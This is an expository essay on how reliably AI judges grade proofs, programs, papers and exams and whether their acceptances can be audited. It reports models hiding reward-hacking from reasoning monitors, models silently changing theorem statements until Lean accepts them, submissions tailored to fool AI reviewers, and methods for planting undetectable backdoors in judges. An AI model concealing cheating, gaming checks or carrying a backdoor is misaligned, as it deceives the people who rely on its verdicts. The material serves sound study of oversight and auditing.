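Judges have more trouble with university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading AI-written proofs for 272 problems, and seven models graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the paper rates as the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. DeepSeek-V3, the harshest judge, rejected 12.3% of the good proofs.

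The bias also varied by subject. Several judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. Some were too strict in complex analysis because they required routine steps that specialists leave out. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric hardly changed how closely its judgments matched those of the experts.

Kong and colleagues tested judges on a collection of 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They deliberately kept proofs on which one model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, so the collection is harder than a random sample. Four of the judges did as follows:

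| Judge | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

In these figures, a rejection counts as correct whatever the reason for it. When Kong and colleagues also required the judge's analysis to match the experts', GPT-5.5's success on invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. In nearly all of its false rejections, GPT-5.5 mistook a customary omission or a harmless choice of notation for a real error.

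Stronger models have come out since these tests, and the proof collections differ too much to combine their results into one error rate. The range of results is still informative, since a judge given a reference solution can look fairly dependable on a few hundred ordinary olympiad proofs, while a similar judge may accept a quarter or more of the incorrect proofs when they are plausible and at doctoral level.

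### Attempts to prove false statements

MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics, avoids most of these difficulties by giving its judges easier questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's three current tests. In one, each problem has a single final answer, and a language model decides whether a response matches it. That judge was right on 99.65% of past responses. In another, models write formal proofs and Lean checks them, because Dekoninck and colleagues consider full written proofs too slow for people to grade and language models too prone to bias to grade them.

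The remaining test, BrokenArXiv, gives a model a false statement to prove. The statements are mostly conjectures and predictions that a recent paper has refuted. One example is the claim that a certain kind of group exists in which two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge needs no mathematics and only has to tell whether the response claims a proof (0 points), changes the statement without saying so (1), admits to changing the statement or failing to prove it (2), or identifies the statement as false (3). The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

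When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved the false statements. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra made no such claim in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 of them and said it could not find a proof in the other 91. Other leading models do worse. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October edition, below the 66.7% that a program would get by always giving up.

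Astra's result bears on judging because a model that tries to prove a false statement has to recognize that its own attempts fail. The result doesn't show that Astra would reject someone else's polished proof of the same statement, since a model can be better at one task than the other. In Kong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 made few reasoning or structural errors in its own proofs, yet errors of those two kinds accounted for almost 90% of the invalid proofs it accepted.

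### Equivalent programs

Whether two programs always give the same output is a larger version of the engineer's question about circuits. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) collected C++, Java and Python programs that people had written for coding contests. They treated two programs as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as different if only one did.

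One of the nine models, Mistral-7B, answered "equivalent" almost every time. It was right on essentially all the equivalent pairs and at most 3% of the others, so it scored about 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. The best model was o4-mini, from 2025. On the easiest problems, it wrongly accepted 5.5% of the nonequivalent pairs and wrongly rejected 17.0% of the equivalent ones. On the hardest, these rates rose to 33.3% and 45.8%. It was also more likely to accept a nonequivalent pair if the two programs had a similar structure. Such a judge therefore tends to miss errors like the engineer's XOR in place of OR, which changes only one gate.

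In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of programs in two unfamiliar programming languages. Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. All the pairs were equivalent, so this result measures only false rejections, and always answering yes, as Mistral did, would have earned a perfect score. The models' verdicts on smaller claims that came up during the proofs are a better guide to false acceptances. The models accepted 27 (6.6%) of the 411 such claims that the solver cvc5 had refuted.

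A correct verdict could also rest on a faulty argument. For one pair of programs that draw a fractal, both Sol and Opus were right to answer "equivalent". But Opus wrote that certain variables matched at a point where they can differ. Sol's argument depended on how the two programs' variables related at that point, but Sol never stated the relation.

### Papers and exam scripts

Most of the proofs in these tests came from language models. Human work varies more in style, and the standard a judge of it has to meet is often unclear because human experts also disagree.

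Conferences already use learned judges on a large scale. In 2026, every paper submitted to the main track of AAAI, a major AI conference, received one clearly labeled AI review, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026). The same article cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers said they use AI.

How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends mostly on the model behind it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors included faulty mathematics, wrong numbers and citations that did not support the text. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share they found. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had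 not been given. When they received the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and found fewer errors.

Human reviewers miss a lot too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. GPT-4, now a very old model, did better.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses mathematics papers whose authors later corrected a mistake. Finding the mistake in a full paper was very hard. False alarms are difficult to count in this test because a judge that flags something the authors never corrected may have found another real error.

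Judging a whole paper's merit is a vaguer task. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Human ratings distinguished the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but no model's ratings did. Gemini gave fairly high scores to some papers that the conference rejected. Using a panel of AI reviewers may not fix this, because extra reviewers add little if they share the same blind spots. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites Baumann and colleagues, who analyzed 75,800 reviews and found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much.

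Marking exams is closer to grading proofs, since the teacher usually has a marking scheme. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested this on a real computer graphics midterm at a Saudi university, with handwritten answers in Arabic and English. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the papers of 60 consenting students, and AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, separately marked 20 of them. The two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.97 and an average absolute difference of 0.85 marks out of 20. Claude's totals were 0.68 marks higher on average. It gave credit for answers with the right keywords but not the right idea, misread students' final multiple-choice answers, and looked at the wrong part of some drawings.

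That is good agreement, but the study used only one human marker, so it can't show whether a second teacher would have come closer. A bias of 0.68 marks could also push a student over a pass mark, and AlGhamdi advises against leaving borderline cases to the AI.

Learned judges can also fail work that deserves to pass. AlGhamdi summarizes a 2024 study by Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, who had GPT-4 grade 252 thermodynamics exams. About 95% of the students it passed deserved to pass, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to. In 2025 Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica used GPT-5 to grade calculus exams and kept only the grades that met strict confidence thresholds. This brought the grades much closer to the human ones but left around 70% of the items for people to mark.

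A model may also favor its own work. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write additional flawed proofs, and they left that model out of their comparison of judges because earlier research had found this bias. But judges of Gonzalez and colleagues' proofs showed almost no favoritism toward models from the same company. Those judges had a rubric and a question with a fairly definite answer. Judging a research report depends more on taste, and a model presumably prefers writing that resembles its own.

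### What learned judges offer

No formal checker could have marked those graphics exams, whereas a learned judge needs only a new prompt to move from calculus to contract law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports on a judge that compared AI answers about statutes with official ones. Measured against human raters, it accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected about 15% of the right ones, often because they were not specific enough. That is accurate enough for many uses when there is an official answer to compare against.

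Learned judges are also fast and cheap. Claude marked all 60 exams in about 45 minutes. Grayzel paid $0.0016 per proof for GPT-OSS-120B, about a hundredth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheaper model agreed with the experts about as often as Opus did, or more often. At that price, a teacher or a journal can have every submission read several times.

Comparing judges with people also reveals human mistakes, which accounted for three of MathArena's five disagreements. Sun and colleagues found the same problem with their contest programs. They examined 72 persistent apparent failures by hand and found that 17 were due to errors in the answer key. Published error rates may therefore make the best models look worse than they are, and the problem will grow as models overtake the people who write the keys.

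All this makes a stronger case for using learned judges to find errors than for using them to decide which papers to accept. If a judge reports a mistake on page 12, the author can check that page and lose only some time to a false alarm, whereas a judge that accepts a flawed paper gives people nothing to check.

### Submissions written to please the judge

Most of these error rates come from submissions that nobody had tailored to the judge, but people whose grades or publications depend on the verdict have a reason to tailor theirs. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, automatically rewriting 60 papers, mostly by changing their style and without adding experiments, raised the AI reviewers' scores. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which introduces a new AI reviewer, reports that review systems, including its own, often failed under deliberate manipulation.

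Appearance can also influence the grading of proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues found that two of their judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, slightly favoured proofs with more mathematical typesetting. GPT-5.2 Pro didn't, so better judges may be less affected by typesetting, but it still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues also report that judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure where human graders saw a missing assumption or a false premise.

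Training a model against a learned judge creates the same pressure without anyone intending it, as von Hippel expects with proof checkers. The flaws that survive training will tend to be those the judge overlooks. The judge's false acceptance rate on ordinary proofs is then weak evidence of its rate on the trained model's proofs, and developers need a different judge or human experts to measure the second rate.

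Someone can also get a flawed proof past a learned judge by submitting many of them. Grayzel's unanimous panel accepted about 7% of flawed proofs. If someone submitted ten different flawed proofs, and the panel's mistakes were independent, the chance that it would accept at least one would be about one half. With a hundred, it would be more than 99%. A sound proof checker rejects every flawed proof, however many are submitted. People who rely on a learned judge therefore have to track how many attempts came before the one it accepted.

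## Whether a learned judge's acceptance can be audited

Suppose a journal publishes a proof because a learned judge passed it, and a mathematician suspects that the proof is wrong. The judge's error rate on other proofs can't establish whether this one is right. The mathematician could referee the proof from scratch, but that would be checking it without using the judge's verdict. To *audit* the acceptance is to get some evidence about whether the proof is right by examining the acceptance, without having to trust the judge or its makers.

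### Four kinds of audit

The word covers at least four activities, and a judge that allows one of them may not allow the others:

| Audit | What the auditor tries to do | What a kernel allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the verdict | Give the same submission to the same judge and compare the answers | Anyone who has the proof can check it again, on another machine or with another kernel |
| Reading the code | Find the rule by which the judge accepts | Each part of the program applies a rule that people have written down elsewhere |
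| Explaining the verdict | Find out what led the judge to accept | The steps of the proof are the whole reason |
| Bounding future errors | Work out how often the judge can be wrong on submissions nobody has tried | If the code follows the rules and the logic is consistent, it never accepts a false theorem |

A kernel allows each of these audits only to a degree. HOL Light discards its proof steps, and everyone who read the code had missed the soundness bugs of 2026. Still, the audits support one another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, people can read both programs to find out why.

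Outsiders can rerun a learned judge if its maker publishes the model's weights (its parameters). OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes two such judges, which label texts according to a policy that the user writes. Anyone can download them and should get the same label by using the same software and random numbers. Reruns are less reliable when a company keeps the model on its own computers, because the company can change or withdraw it without notice.

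A successful rerun shows only that the judge gives the same answer twice. The argument that a learned judge resists the other three audits has four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them, but they state no rule of acceptance.
2. The reasons a judge writes down need not be the ones that produced its verdict.
3. A test sample bounds the judge's errors only on submissions like those in the sample.
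4. Whoever trains the judge can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change its verdicts, that no efficient test detects.

If all four are true, a person who has the judge's weights, written reasons and error-free test record still cannot rule out that its next acceptance will be wrong.

### Reading the weights

Someone who reads the code of Lean's kernel can find the lines that check whether an argument has the type a function expects. A language model has no such lines, but it might follow a rule that researchers could learn to recognize in the numbers it computes with. Finding such rules is one aim of *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside trained models.

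In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was for years to break a model into understandable components and describe how they work together. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). So two of the groups best placed to work out a judge's rule for accepting work from its weights no longer treat that kind of analysis as their main goal.

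More modest tools do work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns a list of numbers, recorded inside the model as it runs, into a passage of English. The other tries to recover the numbers from the passage, and training rewards both copies for a close match. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model treated its situation as a test without stating this in its output. The method might also reveal that an author's fame had influenced a learned judge's verdict.

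But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a passage could help the second copy recover the numbers and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did confirm several of their findings by other methods. Lindsey says that tools that translate internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main defense.

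An auditor can also look for what training changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a specially trained model with the same neuron in the model it was made from. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors from the weights, including backdoors that researchers had planted for study. A journal that knew which public model its judge came from could try the same comparison. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that appears when models cheat for rewards, and detectors for it.

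These methods show that an auditor can learn something from a model's weights, but they are better at raising doubts about an acceptance than at removing them. An auditor who finds a neuron that responds to an author's name has a reason to distrust the verdict. If the search finds nothing suspicious, it is hard to tell how much of the model it covered, whereas someone who reads a kernel to the end has at least looked at all of it.

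### The reasons a judge writes down

An explanation of a verdict is *faithful* if it reports what produced the verdict. Suppose a judge accepts the engineer's circuit and gives a correct reason, that AND distributes over OR. If it gives the same reason when it accepts the faulty version with XOR, something else probably decided both verdicts, such as how similar the formulas look.

Training can make a model's words a worse guide to its behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on it from the company's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer, while signs of cheating in the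 solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before.

That model was solving problems rather than judging them, but developers sometimes reward judges for their reasons too. Kong and colleagues, for example, rewarded their judge for matching what experts had written about a proof. Such a reward can improve a judge's mathematics, but it can also teach it to produce expert-sounding reasons after reaching its verdict some other way. Their tests compared the judge's reasons with the experts', which cannot distinguish between these two effects.

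Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that the gap between a language model's words and its computation can't be closed. The model computes with numbers, and something can always be lost when it converts language into numbers at the input or numbers into language at the output. Mickens concludes that no safeguard can be completely sound if it relies on what a model writes or on language-like features that researchers find inside it. This shows that unfaithful reasons are always possible, but experiments are needed to measure how common they are.

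A judge's stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the judge reached its verdict, because an author can check a reported error directly. This helps less when the judge accepts a proof. It then typically reports that every step follows, and confirming this means checking every step. The judge could also fill in all the steps the author left out, but somebody would still need to check the longer proof.

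Google's comparison run suggests that developers can also keep written reasoning more informative by not grading it, but that may not be enough for long. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

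### What a random sample guarantees

A journal can statistically bound how often a judge accepts flawed proofs without looking inside the judge. Suppose the journal picks 300 proofs at random from a large collection of flawed proofs, and the judge rejects all of them. If the judge's false acceptance rate on the whole collection is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. For p = 1%, this is about 5%, so the journal can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. With n proofs and no mistakes, the bound is roughly 3/n. It holds for any judge, even one built to deceive, as long as the sample is random and the judge treats the tests like any other submission.

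The bound applies to the average over the collection, so it reveals little about unusual proofs. A type of proof that makes up one in 10,000 of the collection has a 97% chance of not appearing among the 300. The judge could accept every flawed proof of this type and still make no errors on the 300. Authors who want a flawed proof accepted will look for such a type.

The best way to audit the judge is to have experts recheck a random sample of the proofs it has accepted. Suppose a journal's judge accepts 30,000 proofs in a year, and experts recheck 300 of them and find nothing wrong. The journal can then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of that year's acceptances were false. Because the sample comes from real submissions, this bound covers proofs submitted by cheats, and the journal doesn't have to assume that test proofs resemble real ones.

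This guarantee covers the journal's record as a whole, not any particular proof. A bound of 1% still allows up to 300 false acceptances among 30,000 proofs. To lower the bound to one in 10,000 by this rule, the experts would have to recheck all 30,000 proofs and notice every error. A person who sneaks in one flawed proof has a 99% chance of escaping a recheck of 300. The guarantee also doesn't extend to next year, when authors may have learned more about the judge's weaknesses.

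### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back data and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants. A journal that buys a learned judge from an outside company runs the same risk.

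Goldwasser and colleagues define the problem precisely. An honest training procedure returns a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1 to any input. A dishonest trainer returns a different classifier h′ and keeps a key. Two conditions have to hold:

- **The backdoor works.** Given any input x, the key lets its holder efficiently find a very similar input x′ for which h′(x′) = −h′(x).
- **Nobody can detect it.** No efficient test can distinguish h′ from h noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the problem.

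The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The altered model contains the public key and checks whether fine details of each input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input where the two models differ, and seeing examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help a tester make new ones.

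The theorem's inputs are lists of numbers, whose last digits can hold a signature. In a written proof, spacing or the choice between synonyms could perhaps hold one.

A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simple training method called random Fourier features, which draws many wave patterns at random and learns only how much each wave should count. The dishonest trainer draws waves that look random but share a hidden regularity, so that one secret shift of the input inverts nearly all of them and reverses the answer. The rest of the training follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data. Even a tester who has the data, the finished classifier and the random numbers behind it can't detect the backdoor if a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve. Cryptographers believe it is,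 because an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. A similar theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, under a different assumption.

The stronger theorem does not cover today's judges, which are much more complicated networks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. The theorems rule out a general test that would clear a judge from an untrusted maker based only on its answers. They are not evidence that any existing judge has a backdoor.

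Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose some training method produced perfectly robust judges, whose verdicts never changed when an author made a tiny edit. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in this method, a tiny edit to any submission could fool the resulting judge, and no efficient test could tell it from a robust one.

The signature trick would also work on a proof checker. A dishonest programmer could write a kernel that accepts any theorem whose name contains a valid signature. No amount of testing would reveal this, but someone reading the code would find a signature check that no rule of logic calls for. Nobody yet has a comparable way to read a learned judge.

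### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The buyer of a judge might try to disable any backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor based on signatures can survive a little further training of the model. They also analyzed adding random noise to each input to scramble any hidden signal. That can work if the buyer knows roughly how large the signal is, but a trainer who learns what noise the buyer will add can design around it. Random noise would also introduce errors into a written proof.

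*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives a more elegant method, which works when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For example, a linear function f satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To get f(x) from a model that may contain a backdoor, the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query looks random on its own, so neither carries a signal the attacker hid in x. If the model is correct on nearly all random inputs, the difference is very likely to equal f(x).

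The paper extends the idea to labels that are close to linear functions, polynomials and one further class. It leaves open whether the idea also works for broader families common in real data. No known formula of this kind recovers the verdict on a written proof from the verdicts on random texts.

The outlook for auditing is better if the attacker is an outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) assumes that the secret rule for triggering the backdoor reaches the model only through the labels of these examples. The model must then learn the rule from the examples, so a defender who has as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

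Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate, and the defender's were 85% to 93% accurate. In the other version, the rule depended on the remainder after multiplying the 16 numbers by secret weights, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. The attacker's models partly memorized their training examples, but both sides did no better than chance on new sequences. The two sides also did about equally well on three published backdoors, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of words.

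The defender in these experiments needs the weights and labeled triggers, which may be hard to get. A journal might have some after a scandal, in the form of flawed proofs that the judge had passed for no apparent reason. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked well for simple rules, but when a trigger had to contain ten particular strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

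None of this stops the judge's maker, who can choose the weights and random numbers as well as the data. Kaneko points out that every known cryptographic backdoor depends on that kind of control.

### Judges from different makers

A journal that distrusts one maker can require acceptances from two judges whose makers don't cooperate. This seems to be the best practical response to the theorem about signatures. The second judge should be about as likely to reject a flawed proof with the first maker's hidden signature as any other flawed proof. The author would need both keys to open both backdoors, and would have to fit both signatures into one text.

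The protection is weaker against outsiders, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Kaneko's simple triggers worked on models from four developers, so examples planted in a popular source might affect both of the journal's judges. The protection is weaker still against ordinary mistakes, because AI reviewers tend to agree too much. Training the judges on different data should help, and a journal can measure how much by counting the flawed proofs that both accept.

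Separately written kernels for Lean have also shared a bug, but developers could find the faulty code in each kernel and repair it. When two learned judges make the same mistake, developers have no corresponding lines of code to compare, and retraining either judge can change its verdicts on other submissions.

### Proof that a particular model gave the verdict

Cryptography can also help the auditor. The owner of a judge can publish a digital fingerprint of its weights and attach to each verdict a short proof that the model with this fingerprint, given this submission, output "accept". Anyone can check the proof quickly without running the model, and the owner can keep the weights secret. Such a proof stops a company from substituting a cheaper model or changing verdicts for friends, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model.

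It would be a mistake to read this as a proof that the submission is correct. The reasoning would have to go like this:

1. The model accepted this submission.
2. Whatever the model accepts is correct.
3. Therefore this submission is correct.

The cryptographic proof establishes only the first line. The second line is the judge's soundness, and a language model that sometimes accepts flawed proofs is not sound. When it accepts one, its owner can still produce a valid certificate of that acceptance. For a kernel, people try to establish the second line by reading the code or, as with Candle, by proving the program correct.

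A company could also prove that it trained the judge as promised. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this defense but note that their stronger backdoor leaves the prescribed training procedure unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The buyer would therefore have to supply those numbers, demand a proof that they were properly random, or get them from several servers that are not all dishonest. Even then, the method suits only buyers who know exactly what training they want, so it doesn't help a journal that hires a company for its expertise. Honestly trained judges also make mistakes.

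### Human referees and unread kernels

Editors have always relied on judges whose workings nobody can inspect. Nobody can examine a referee's brain to find the rule it uses to accept papers, and a true rerun is impossible because a referee who sees the same paper again will remember it. Referees explain their verdicts, but psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give confident but wrong explanations of their decisions. Few journals measure how often their referees err, and the experiment with a planted flaw at a machine-learning conference suggests that referees miss many errors.

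In some ways a learned judge is easier to audit than a human referee. A researcher with the weights can submit the same proof a thousand times, change one line to see whether the verdict changes, or record the model's internal activations. An editor who trusts referees therefore needs a reason other than opacity to reject learned judges.

An author also usually doesn't know who the referee will be and can't test thousands of drafts on that person beforehand, whereas anyone with access to a learned judge can do so overnight. Referees trained in different places, so a trick that fools one may not fool another. A corrupt referee can let through a handful of papers, but a backdoor in a popular judge would work at every journal that used that judge. Editors can also question referees and stop inviting careless ones.

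The other objection is that hardly anyone who relies on a kernel has read it. Most users trust that other people have, which looks much like trusting the maker of a learned judge. The people who did read Lean's kernel also missed several bugs for years. The objection is right that readable code alone does not protect users.

An error found by one skeptic is easier to act on in a proof checker than in a learned judge. Nobody had to trust Gopinathan about the Collatz bug, because anyone could run the short proof of False and see Lean accept it, and the repaired kernel could then recheck old proofs. A skeptic who finds a flawed proof that a learned judge has passed shows only that the judge makes mistakes, and its makers had probably already published an error rate. Someone would still have to find out which of its other acceptances were false, and rerunning a retrained judge on them would only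 produce more verdicts of the same kind.

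## What the formal statement leaves out

Reading a kernel's code or running a second kernel can help show that a formal statement has a proof, but not that it is the right statement. Suppose the formal statement about the engineer's faulty design, a AND (b XOR c), includes an extra assumption that b and c are never both 1. XOR and OR agree whenever that holds, so Lean accepts a proof that the faulty circuit is equivalent to the old one. The proof is correct, but the chip will still fail when all three wires carry a 1.

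A formal statement is *faithful* if it expresses what the person meant. Experts used to write nearly all formal statements by hand. Now AI systems often produce them by translating ordinary language, which is called *autoformalization*, and a translation can be unfaithful without causing an error in Lean.

### Four ways to prove the wrong theorem

A theorem is *vacuous* if nothing satisfies its assumptions. Suppose a student writes that 3<sup>x</sup> = 5 and that therefore 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The step is wrong, because multiplying 5 by 3² gives 45. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, take this example from a test of AI translators, one of which turned the step into Lean like this:

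```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The translator made x a natural number (ℕ). The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, so no natural number satisfies the assumption, and any conclusion follows from it, including 51. A teacher who relied on Lean here would pass a wrong step. According to Tolmach and Klaus, every specially trained translator in the test made silent corrections of this kind, and the problem was worst in the translators that handled correct statements best.

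A definition can also differ from the one the reader has in mind. One textbook theorem says that if a collection of matrices (square grids of numbers) contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each, it contains the identity matrix, which plays the role of 1. The theorem assumes that every member has an inverse. But functions in Lean have to return something for every input, so Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. A collection containing only the zero matrix then meets both conditions but lacks the identity. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI translated the theorem without the assumption about inverses. One of three human reviewers gave the translation full marks, and the other two gave it 5 and 2 out of 10.

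Other translations drop a condition. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which the solver must find how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12. Lean accepted a proof that the answer is 3 and another that the answer is 6.

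Even a faithful statement can mislead when the screen hides part of it. Lean's type `Fin 2` has only the values 0 and 1, and its arithmetic wraps around, so 1 + 1 is 0. In this type 2 means 0, and Lean rightly accepts a proof that 2 = 0. By default, though, it displays the theorem as "2 = 0" without the type. Anyone who enters "2 = 0" back into Lean gets a false statement about natural numbers. Freek Wiedijk calls a proof assistant *Pollack-consistent*, after the computer scientist Randy Pollack, if it reads the formulas it prints as roughly the same formulas. He found that many proof assistants fail this test. Users can tell Lean to show the types, but they have to suspect a problem first.

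Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to come to light, because the statement is usually false and attempts to prove it fail. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a well-known algebra textbook. An exercise about an odd prime p and a positive whole number n claims that (1 + p) raised to the power p<sup>n−2</sup> does not leave remainder 1 when divided by p<sup>n</sup>, but omits the requirement that n be at least 2. In Lean, subtracting 2 from the natural number 1 gives 0, so for n = 1 and p = 3 the exercise falsely claims that 4 does not leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. An AI system called Aristotle found this counterexample. When a statement is too weak, as with the candies, the proof goes through and people have no reason to look again.

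### How often translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested eight AI systems on 227 statements from four university textbooks. Each system translated the statements into Lean without proving them. A translation *compiles* if Lean accepts it as well formed. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared each translation that compiled with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a translation as faithful if both models gave it at least 9.

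The best of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and test its code. It got 198 statements to compile in Lean, and the judges accepted 131 of them. Three human reviewers examined the other 67 without having seen the judges' grades and, by majority, found 54 unfaithful. At least 27% of the statements that compiled therefore meant something different from the textbook.

By switching the agent's tools on and off, Zhang and colleagues could see where the unfaithful statements came from:

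| Tools given to GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Accepted by both judges | Compiled but not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| Error messages and search | 189 | 132 | 57 |
| Error messages, search and a first draft by another model | 198 | 131 | 67 |

Giving the AI Lean's error messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations but multiplied the unfaithful ones by about eight. An AI that keeps editing until Lean stops reporting errors can succeed by changing the claim. Among runs with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of those that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Part of this drop must be due to difficulty, since harder statements take more attempts, but if a statement took many steps to compile, that is still a reason to read it closely.

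Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they translated exercises from that algebra textbook. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, retrying after each error, got at least one Lean statement to compile for 95.5% of the 1,966 exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 rated only 51.2% of Codex's files as faithful and another 38.4% as partly faithful. These ratings don't yield an error rate, because nobody compared them with experts' ratings and they include files that did not compile. Some failures across the systems were blatant. A model might replace the conclusion with the proposition "True", which anyone can prove, or define the property in question as "True", so that every number has it.

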